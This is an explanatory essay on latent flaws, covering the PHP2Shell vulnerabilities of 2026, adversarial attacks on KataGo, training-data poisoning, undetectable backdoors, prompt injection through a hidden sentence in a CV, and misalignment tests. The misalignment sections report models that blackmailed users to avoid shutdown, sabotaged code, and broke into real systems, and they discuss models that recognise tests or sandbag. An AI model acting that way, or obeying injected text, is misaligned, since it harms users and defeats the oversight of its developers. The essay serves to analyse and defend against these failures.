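Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory, and potentially affected almost every Intel processor since 1995. Spectre tricks another program into leaking its secrets and also works on chips from AMD and Arm. The processors met their specifications, which covered the results of a calculation but not the traces it left in the cache. The flaws had existed for more than twenty years when several teams found them independently in 2017.

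Operating systems blocked Meltdown by hiding nearly all of the kernel's memory while an ordinary program runs. As a result, the processor has to switch memory maps whenever the program needs the kernel to do something, such as read a file. Programs that mostly calculate lost almost no speed, but early tests by the software company Red Hat found that some databases slowed by 8% to 19%.

Spectre was harder to fix. Developers had to find the risky places in each program and add instructions that stop the processor from guessing there. In 2019, researchers at Google concluded that software alone could not fully fix the problem on existing chips. Intel's first updates to the chips' built-in instructions made some computers restart unexpectedly, so Intel told customers to stop installing them. It never issued updates for some older models. Later processors had some protection in hardware, but this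 didn't help machines already in use.

These attacks usually leave no trace in ordinary logs. A company that rented space on a shared server in 2016 can't find out whether another customer read its private key. If the company's website didn't use forward secrecy, anyone who has that key and recordings of its encrypted traffic from that year can still decrypt them.

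## The PHP flaws of October 2026, from first warning to patch

PHP is a free programming language for websites that runs on the web server and builds a page when a visitor requests it. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Its developers had known the root cause of one of them for two years, and they could have changed the code at any time, whereas a chip can't be rewired once it is in a customer's computer.

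PHP runs more than 70% of the websites whose language outsiders can detect, according to Business Today's *What is PHP, and why did a decades old programming language take government websites down?* These include Wikipedia and every site built with WordPress. Many owners of these sites don't know they depend on PHP. "You don't buy PHP; you buy a website," says Patrick Jordens, who works for a cybersecurity company, in IO+'s *PHP vulnerabilities expose the risks of hidden dependencies* (2026).

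### Clean-up code and half-built data

PHP usually limits how much memory one request for a page may use, so that a badly written page can't use up all the server's memory. When a request reaches the limit, PHP stops what it is doing and jumps to its clean-up code, which prepares for the next request. The flaw CVE-2026-109618 occurs at this point. The clean-up code treats all data as complete, so if PHP was still building a piece of data when it jumped, the code acts on whatever the unfinished part of memory contains.

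The other flaw, CVE-2026-109619, comes from incomplete clean-up. A PHP process handles many requests one after another, and leftovers from one request can still be there when the next begins. *php2shell*, an account by the large web host OVHcloud, traces both flaws to how PHP interrupts a request that has run out of memory.

An attacker who could make a request fail at a particular moment might use the two flaws to read passwords and keys from the server's memory, or even to run commands on the server without logging in. They became known as PHP2Shell, after the "shell", a program that accepts such commands. Each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, even a carefully written website could be vulnerable.

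### The warning of 2004

The security researcher Stefan Esser described the same hazard on July 14, 2004, in *PHP memory_limit remote vulnerability* (Esser, 2004). About two weeks earlier, another researcher had published a flaw in the Apache web server that many people rated as low risk. Esser explained that this flaw let attackers push PHP to its memory limit in places that nobody had meant to be interrupted. He built a working exploit, then found similar routes that did not need the Apache flaw. Bressers (2004) wrote in a bug report at the software company Red Hat that PHP "can abort in unsafe places".

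Documents from 2004 show that Esser privately warned software distributors on July 7, and that PHP had released a corrected version by the time the advisory came out a week later. This contradicts some 2026 news reports, which made it sound as if everyone had ignored the warning. CNN Chile's *La mayor amenaza a la seguridad de internet llevaba 22 años latente* says it went practically unnoticed for decades.

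That correction evidently didn't stop PHP from jumping to its clean-up code at other unsafe moments. In 2020 another researcher found a related problem, which the maintainers partly fixed, according to CNN Chile. So the 2026 flaws are probably better described as new cases of an old hazard than as one bug that survived for 22 years. The Google-owned security company Wiz traced them to PHP 5.4, released in 2012. On that evidence they lasted about 14 years, though PHP has not published a full list of affected versions.

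### Two years without a fix

In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's source code. The budget was too small to cover everything, so the auditors concentrated on the most critical parts, according to *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) from the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays for much of PHP's development. Clubic's *Ces failles critiques de PHP dormaient depuis des années* (2026) reports that a core developer identified the root cause of what became CVE-2026-109618 while fixing one of the problems from the audit.

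Nobody had a practical attack, so the team worked on clearer problems first. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* describes why the repair then stalled. Some of the proposed fixes could have broken existing programs or made it easier to knock a site offline, and others required changes to extensions that outsiders maintain. The security team wanted everyone to agree on one approach but could not get that agreement.

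The worry about breaking programs was reasonable. The fix changed nearly 200 files and took more than 10,000 lines of code, according to a summary of a Wall Street Journal article in Freedom Bunker's *AI Discovers Critical Security Flaw Affecting Technology Behind 70% Of All Websites* (2026). It also changed how PHP behaves. OVHcloud warns programmers that a script that exceeds its memory limit now stops without running the closing steps it used to run. But once the team had proof of an attack, it settled on a fix, wrote it and released it in only ten weeks.

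PHP also had few people to do the work. The foundation had one full-time employee, its executive director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu*. Their workload was growing. Between July and October 2026, the security team published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

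The foundation accepted the blame on the day of the release, in a post called *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that "the delay was a structural failure", which the foundation attributed to the security team's decision-making and lack of resources. The team now plans to decide by majority when it can't agree, and to bring in the foundation's leaders earlier, according to Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*. More money had begun to arrive before the crisis, when the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant in May for a new security team.

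### Three teams in August

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI invited the security company Calif to join Patch the Planet, a program that gives access to OpenAI's models to people who look for flaws in open-source software. Calif researcher Ryan Austin examined PHP with the model GPT-5.6 Sol and had found several ways to attack it by August 1. OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70% de las webs* gives the later dates. Calif reported the first flaw on August 11 and sent a demonstration three days later, and PHP confirmed on August 15 that it worked. Wiz found the problem on August 19, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and reported it on August 24.

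OpenAI had independently identified the same cause on August 11, the day of Calif's report, and reported another route on September 18. These rediscoveries were partly connected, because Wiz also took part in Patch the Planet and used one of the same models as Calif.

Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik probably overstated the difficulty when he said, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, that the bug had gone unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Wiz estimated that one researcher with AI had done in a week what would have taken a large team months, which suggests that a well-funded human team could have exploited the bug. Esser had exploited the 2004 version by hand and called some of the routes quite easy.

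People also guided the search. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the consultant Daniel Card says a human decided where to look, starting from the 2004 bug. Calif had a good source on that bug because Esser had joined the company in the spring, as *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) announced.

### Known defect, unknown exploit

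The maintainers had known since 2024 that PHP could leave half-built data behind when it ran out of memory, but they did not know that an outsider could use this to take over a server. Infobae's *Una inteligencia artificial encontró en dos días cómo explotar una falla* (2026) likewise reports that the hard part was turning a known risk into a working attack, which meant trying many combinations until one got past the server's protections. The vulnerability therefore remained latent even after the defect was known, as with glibc in 2014 until Ormandy's team produced an exploit.

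The PHP team already had this bug on its list in 2025, so a better search for unknown bugs would not have helped. The team needed a reason to prioritize it. Esser's exploit could have been that reason because, although it used different parts of PHP, it had shown that interruptions of this kind could be dangerous.

Between 2024 and 2026, AI made looking for an attack much less work. Austin said Calif had used only publicly available models, so criminals could have run the same search. Maintainers who set a bug aside because it would take too much work to exploit therefore need to reassess it whenever the tools improve.

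### The leak and the release

The PHP project kept the reports secret while it wrote the fix, and gave advance copies to Linux distributors and some other companies so that their users could update at once. It planned to publish on October 22 at 14:00 UTC. *PHP2Shell: Finding the Needles in a 250,000 Request Haystack*, from the internet infrastructure company Fastly, combines the foundation's account of the last day with web traffic that Fastly recorded.

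| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread online, with a wrong release time and a wrong severity score of 10 |
| October 20, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves it forward to October 21 |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake; it deletes the video, but copies circulate |
| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after PHP2Shell |
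| October 21, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP's scheduled release |

IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* says that a working attack tool leaked on October 20 and forced PHP to bring the release forward. But the foundation says that only the CVE numbers and some false details were circulating when it changed the date. Fastly's records fit the foundation's account, since they contain no tool with that name until the next morning.

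Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the foundation sharply criticized Chainguard because attackers could study the fixed software and work out the flaws while most users still had no fix to install. That was a real danger, but Chainguard did not trigger the scanning, which had begun almost four hours earlier. Calif's video is a more likely cause, though Fastly declines to guess what prompted any particular tool.

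Someone may have known about the flaws even earlier. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that the attempt four days before disclosure hit one of Amazon's honeypots, which are servers set up as bait for attackers. Barron said there had been no reported exploitation before the fix. Both can be true, because an attempt on a bait server doesn't show that anyone had broken into a real one.

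Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the release and millions by the next day. These figures include attempts by some people who meant no harm. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools with PHP2Shell in their names up to midday on October 22. About a third had labels that presented them as defensive, such as "authorized exposure check", though an attacker can use such a label too.

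### Governments switch off their websites

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix immediately, and the US National Security Agency gave similar advice. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. In the Netherlands, the shutdowns affected DigiD (the login for public services), hospital websites and the Port of Rotterdam. Finland's state IT provider suspended public government services, and France took down local government sites.

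Australia's cybersecurity agency took down cyber.gov.au, the site that hosted its advice about the flaws. The American company BambooHR, whose software handles personnel records, warned customers that payrolls might be disrupted.

Some sites stayed down after October 21 because their operators were waiting for a patch for their particular software or testing one. In the first days, these shutdowns did more visible damage than the attackers did. They may still have been the right choice for a tax office or a hospital, where a few hours offline would do much less harm than a break-in.

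### Counting the servers without a fix

Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 32.5 million services still vulnerable. On November 19, four weeks after the release, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) cited Censys as finding that PHP2Shell had exposed over 50 million servers and that more than half were still unpatched. Other counts are much lower, partly because they measure different things.

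| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, cited by Business Today | Potentially vulnerable copies of PHP | over 22.6 million |
| VirusTotal, cited by Information Age | Internet addresses running PHP | over 5 million |
| Georgios Smaragdakis of Delft University of Technology, citing measurements, in IO+ | Servers running PHP | over 4 million |
| Shodan, cited by IBTimes UK | Machines running PHP 8.1 or older | about 884,000 |

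One machine can run several services and one service can carry many websites, so none of these numbers converts directly into another.

Censys also relied on the version number that each server reports. Distributors often backport a fix, which means they add it to an old version, and the version number may then stay the same. OVHcloud runs more than six million websites on fifteen versions of PHP. Eight of those versions had no official fix, so its engineers wrote their own. A scan based on version numbers could list all of those sites as vulnerable.

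Scans can also err in the other direction. An administrator may install the fix but forget to restart PHP, which keeps running the old code. A server can also be set to hide its version, and Tom's Hardware reported that many administrators chose that setting after the flaws became public. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that teams using external scans got misleading answers in both directions. The Censys figures are good evidence that very many servers went without a fix for weeks, but they are not good evidence of the exact number.

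Sources also disagree about how many servers run a version past its end of life, which no longer gets regular fixes from the PHP project. Tom's Hardware puts the share at nearly 73% and Smaragdakis at 60% to 70%. Shodan's 884,000 machines would be only about a fifth of the four million Smaragdakis mentions, but Shodan could not read the version of hundreds of thousands more.

An old version number alone doesn't show whether a server is safe. PHP published minimal fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which it no longer supported, but only as source code that users had to build themselves. Users of older versions needed help from a host or distributor, or had to upgrade, which can break old programs.

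### Less damage than people feared

About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Most of the break-ins were on Palo Alto firewalls (devices that filter network traffic) whose owners had left the administration pages open to the internet. By November 19, the security company Dream had identified dozens of compromised firewalls, and suspected China-linked hackers had used PHP2Shell to get into a network affiliated with the US government, according to Cybernews.

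TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* says credit likely goes to address space layout randomization (ASLR), a feature of modern operating systems that puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory. An attacker who can corrupt PHP's memory still has to find the right location, and a wrong guess usually only crashes the process.

ASLR slowed attackers but did not make the flaws harmless. Researchers at the company VulnCheck built an exploit that worked despite it on a range of recent PHP versions, according to IlSoftware.it's *PHP2Shell supera anche ASLR*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded attackers running their own code on honeypots, which were deliberately easy targets. This proves that the attack works outside a laboratory, but not that it works on a typical website.

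In another test, somebody put Bitcoin worth about $2,000 on an unpatched server and invited the public to steal it, and a hacker broke in after about 19 hours, as Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* reports. A determined person could evidently get into a chosen server within a day, but the test didn't show whether anyone could get into millions of servers automatically.

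The difficulty of the attack probably did more than patching to keep the number of break-ins low. Patching cannot be the main reason if anything like half of the servers were unpatched. Filters in front of the servers may also have helped, since Cloudflare had switched on protection for its customers about nine hours before the disclosure.

Some break-ins may not be known yet. Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs the security company Dvuln, told Information Age that confirmed cases usually surface weeks or months later. Japan's computer emergency center warned that a server without the known traces of an attack could still have been compromised.

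### The next round of flaws

The attention PHP2Shell drew to PHP soon led to the discovery of more flaws. Within days the project disclosed a related one, CVE-2026-115560, which was dangerous only with an unusual combination of settings, and left the fix for the next regular release, on November 19. The update for the 8.5 series, PHP 8.5.13, fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Seven of the vulnerabilities scored 9.2, the same as PHP2Shell, as Network Security Magazine's *PHP Fixes 7 Critical Flaws* reports, though several of them can also be exploited only with particular settings.

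Operators who rushed to install the October fix therefore had to update again four weeks later. Those on PHP 8.2 will soon need a larger upgrade, because the project stops issuing security fixes for that version on December 31, 2026.

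## AI models as trusted components

The PHP team could fix PHP2Shell because engineers could point to code that ran at the wrong moment. When an AI model misbehaves, there is usually no such code, because its behavior comes from weights, often billions of numbers, that nobody wrote by hand. Developers start with random weights, run the model on examples, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to what they want. The trained model may be able to translate a letter or write a program, but a reviewer can't read its weights as a list of rules.

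An AI model has a latent flaw if some input or situation makes it behave badly and the people relying on it don't know this. Nobody can trace such a flaw to a commit or search other models for the same faulty line of code. People can also disagree about whether a chatbot's odd answer is a flaw at all, whereas a server that returns 60,000 characters in reply to a few letters is plainly malfunctioning.

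Training can accidentally leave a vulnerability in an AI model, or an attacker can plant one. The model can also learn a goal or habit that its developers' tests don't reveal.

### A trick that beat superhuman Go programs

The best-documented accidental weakness is in AI models that play Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. By 2022, the free program KataGo played far better than any human. It had learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed any weakness that was easy to find.

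In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could check how KataGo would respond to any position, as anyone with a copy can.

The first attack on KataGo exploited the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for empty territory that still has enemy stones in it, even doomed ones. The attacker left stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Because this attack could be dismissed as a technicality, the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too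 early and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured all of it. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

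Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but its strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. KataGo had built its record against opponents who were trying to play well, so that record was poor evidence of how it would perform against an opponent looking for a weakness.

### Repairs that stopped only the old attack

KataGo's developer responded by adding the attack to the program's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games began from hand-written positions containing such rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker.

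In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained the attacker further against the repaired program. With 8% of the computing used for the defense, the attacker learned a slight variation on the old trick that raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of its games at a moderate level of search.

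The team also tried nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender improved in turn. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. The team then built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters the positions these attacks create.

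The repairs helped somewhat. Against KataGo's May 2024 version, the best ring attack won 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move, a lower rate than against the unrepaired program, and attacks on a defender that searched deeply took more computing to train. But the extra training mostly protected KataGo against attacks very similar to its training examples, whereas human beginners can learn to avoid the ring trick from a short explanation. The fix for Heartbleed, by contrast, was a single comparison that covers every possible message length.

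### Planting a trigger with 250 documents

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can try to plant a backdoor through poisoning, which means publishing documents in which a chosen phrase, the trigger, is followed by the behavior the attacker wants.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that 250 poisoned documents affected all of them similarly, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

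The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a poisoned document has about 1,000 tokens, 250 such documents make up roughly one millionth of the training text. An attacker who needed to poison even 0.1% of the text would have to write about 260,000 documents.

In the main experiments the trigger only made the model produce gibberish. A backdoor that makes a model do something complicated, such as adding a subtle flaw to a program, may need more documents. The leading commercial models are also larger than those in the study and go through much more training after this first stage.

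### Recovering the rule behind a trigger

If a backdoor's trigger is a single phrase, a developer who discovers the phrase can block it. But a trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence pattern, and then an attacker can always write another example. To block every example, the developer needs to know the rule that determines which inputs activate the backdoor.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't plant a rule that is easy for the attacker to install but impossible for the defender to learn. The attacker's training procedure takes a set of examples, each marked as a trigger or not, and produces a model that reacts to triggers. A defender with as many marked examples can run the same procedure and get a model that reacts to nearly the same inputs. Suppose the procedure produces a backdoor that misses a share *ε*₁ of triggers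 and reacts wrongly to a share *ε*₀ of other inputs. For the defender's version:

share of inputs it gets wrong ≤ the larger of *ε*₀ and *ε*₁

If the attacker's method misses 2% of triggers and has a 1% false alarm rate, the defender can learn the rule with an error of at most 2%. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker can't install it by poisoning either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker and the defender both succeeded. When it depended on a problem that cryptographers consider hard, neither did better than chance.

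The proof assumes that the defender has the model's weights, knows the training procedure and already has examples of the trigger. A defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such examples, so the method can't reveal a latent backdoor. After the first attack, it could let the defender block the whole family of triggers instead of one phrase at a time.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

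In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest supplier who trains a model for a customer can put a backdoor in any model, and that the customer can't detect it if they can only send the model inputs and look at the outputs.

In this method, the supplier adds a check that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the supplier wants. Only the supplier has the private key, so a customer could test the model for years without producing a valid signature.

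A customer who can inspect the model's internals might notice the added check. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for certain learning methods, a supplier can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The supplier only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. People had a similar worry about the NIST curves, whose seeds were supposed to be random.

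Both results depend on standard assumptions in cryptography, and the second covers only some kinds of model. They imply that a customer can't rule out a backdoor by testing alone, and has to find out who trained the model and how. Some backdoors can still be detected, since a careless attacker may leave obvious signs.

### Goals and habits that tests may miss

Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues goals or has habits that its developers did not intend. They test for misalignment by placing the model in an invented situation and watching what it does. In some of these experiments in 2025, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four more failures in leading models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These experiments show that tests can uncover bad behavior, but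 they do not show how much of it the tests miss.

Accidents can also reveal a model's habits. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic at first told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later retreated from that position, according to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In September, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

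In August, Anthropic also estimated the chance that its models had serious problems nobody had found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting the models' behavior in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company gives four reasons:

- Experience with its earlier models makes such a problem unlikely.
- Experiments with training methods designed to produce bad models make it somewhat unlikely.
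- The methods used to train the current models make it somewhat unlikely.
- Tests of the current models make it unlikely.

None of the four reasons alone makes a hidden problem "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how well they combine. If each reason cut the odds of a problem by a factor of three and all four were independent, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. If they all share one weakness, the true reduction may be closer to three. They probably aren't fully independent. For example, experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests would have caught problems in those models too.

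One possible shared weakness is that models may recognize when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden bad goal, and that a model without one always passes the tests. If a model with a bad goal would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to 0.6%. If it would pass 80% of the time because it recognizes the tests, a pass lowers the chance only to 8.2%.

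In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, as Anthropic claimed, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

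The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its safety is no evidence that it would be trustworthy with greater abilities, and its successor may not be safe. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued in a post that tests for misalignment are less reliable than developers present them to be. Besides recognizing tests, models might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or testers might fail to bring out everything the models can do.

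Anthropic wrote in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," as quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company warned that results can depend on details such as whether a question is multiple-choice, and that single-question tests miss problems that develop over a long conversation.

### Prompt injection

Unlike these flaws, prompt injection is well known in the field. It happens when a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so.

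The attack resembles SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that current language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model receives its instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Nothing in how it works firmly separates the instructions from the CV, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

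Developers can reduce the risk by training models to give priority to the real instructions, marking outside text as data, or trying to detect attacks, but none of these methods is guaranteed to work. If a defense stops 99.9% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who sends one message to each of a million users can expect about 1,000 successes.

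One fair reply to this argument is that companies give employees access to bank accounts even though people can be tricked too, so models shouldn't have to be perfect either. But an attacker can practice on a copy of the model a company uses, then send the message that works to every company using that model. Attackers can't do this with employees, who differ from one another and can't be copied.

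One promising approach is to make the whole system safe even if the model isn't. A 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich tries to do this with two models. One plans the task from the user's request alone, and the other reads outside text but can't take any actions. A hidden instruction in an email then can't add a step such as "send money". It could still change information used in a planned step, such as an address, so the system also has to control where each piece of information may go.

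This supports David C's advice to treat the model as easily confused and to limit what it can do. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, it may be better not to use a language model for the task. The weakness has been known since 2022, but nobody has a full list of messages that would exploit it in a particular product, so individual attacks can still be latent.

### What a patch means for a model

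A software patch usually changes only a few lines of a program. Developers can make a similarly narrow fix to a model only if they can state a precise rule for the behavior they want. One such rule stopped KataGo from passing too early. It blocked the first Go attack completely, and the patched program played about as well as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search.

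For most flaws, nobody can state such a rule, so developers retrain the model on examples of better behavior. Retraining alters weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so fixing one answer can make another worse. When Tseng and colleagues trained a defender over nine rounds, they accepted that it might play ordinary Go less well. Developers also need to repeat old safety tests, because the retrained model may fail some that the previous version passed.

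A filter is quicker to add. It is usually a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that looks dangerous. A strict filter blocks harmless requests too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in a reply reprinted by thezvi that the company's protections against biological weapons produce many false alarms, that biologists joke about them, and that competitors use this to win customers. Simple filters are also easy to get around because users can rephrase a blocked sentence in many ways.

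Filters can also have latent flaws. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters. The company then revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, one of the risks such filters are meant to reduce.

If an update makes a model worse, its developer can roll back to the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users too much. A rollback takes little time if the developer has kept the old version running, but it brings back any flaws that the update fixed. It can't remove a flaw that has been in every version.

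The developer can also withdraw a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a model they relied on, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. The reaction shows that people can come to depend on one model's particular behavior, although OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o because of a dangerous flaw. Businesses face a similar problem when they have tested their products with a model that the developer is about to withdraw.

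### Weights that nobody can recall

All these options assume that the developer controls the computers running the model. Some companies instead publish a model's weights so that anyone can download them. This lets outsiders study the model, run it privately and keep using it if the company closes. But the company can't make anyone delete a copy or install a better version.

Free software has the same problem, as the Heartbleed servers showed, but model weights are harder to fix. Many users retrain a downloaded model, which gives them a new set of weights. If the original developer releases a repaired model, those users can't just apply the repair to theirs, and may have to repeat their training and tests on the new version. A flaw can therefore spread to many models derived from the original, much as MIT's mistake survived in FreeBSD's copy of the code.

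When a developer hosts a model, a separate program may block dangerous requests. That filter doesn't necessarily come with the downloadable weights, and someone who runs their own copy can leave it out or retrain the model to remove its refusals. If researchers later find that the model has a dangerous ability, withdrawing the model from the developer's website won't affect existing copies.

### Authority for agents

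A chatbot that follows an instruction hidden in a web page may only give a bad answer, but a personal agent with access to its owner's email, files and bank account could send the files to a stranger or pay a false invoice. David C suggests that developers assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool available to the model.

The post recommends that a model reading something from an outside party should have no more power than that party. This rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an agent that reads email from strangers couldn't make payments, because its owner wouldn't let a stranger make them. This makes agents less convenient, since many people want one so that it can read a plumber's invoice and pay it.

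Models that write code have less direct authority, but if reviewers trust them and check their work less carefully, their mistakes can become latent vulnerabilities in other programs. AI companies face this risk too, because they use models to build their next models. According to a critic quoted by thezvi, Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Amodei responded that this was ordinary business.

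Companies also use their newest models internally before releasing them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June. A risk assessment timed for the public release would have missed the first four months. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model at its release.

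Many businesses now build their products on a few companies' models, so one flaw can affect all of them at once. Switching suppliers may give less protection than it seems to. The ring attack on KataGo also beat other Go programs trained in similar ways. Language models from different companies share methods and much of their training text, so they may well share some weaknesses too.

### Whether models are easier to repair than old software

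In some ways an AI model should be easier to repair than a component like OpenSSL. A company that hosts its own model can add a filter within hours and can change the model for every customer at once, so there is no long patch gap. Developers also replace their models every few months, while parts of OpenBSD's network code stayed in place for 27 years. A flaw specific to one model may be gone before many attackers learn about it.

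This argument is strong when the developer knows about the flaw and has a working fix. Developers can distribute fixes to a hosted model quickly, so the hardest parts are finding the flaw and confirming that the fix removed it.

Replacing a model doesn't necessarily remove its flaws. KataGo's weakness remained in several repaired versions. If a developer trains the next model on the same web pages, any poisoned documents may be in the data again. All current language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A flaw in the systems around a model can outlast the model itself. The filter gap at Anthropic lasted eleven months, longer than many models stay current.

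Because companies replace models quickly, each one also has a short track record. A company may retire a model just as researchers begin to understand its weaknesses, and some of what they learned may not apply to the next one. Updating everyone at once can spread a mistake as quickly as a fix, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update.

Some effects of a flawed model remain after it is replaced. An agent may have sent out private files or made a payment that nobody can reverse. Code the model wrote can stay in use for decades, and its flaws will persist until somebody finds and fixes them.

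## Designing systems that can be audited

A component is auditable if someone other than its maker can check what it does and find out where people use it. AI models are hard to audit because nobody can read their weights as a list of rules. People can read an ordinary program's source code, but that isn't enough to audit the program, because computers run a translated version that can contain instructions missing from the source.

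### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how to attack this step in a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, builds the attack in stages:

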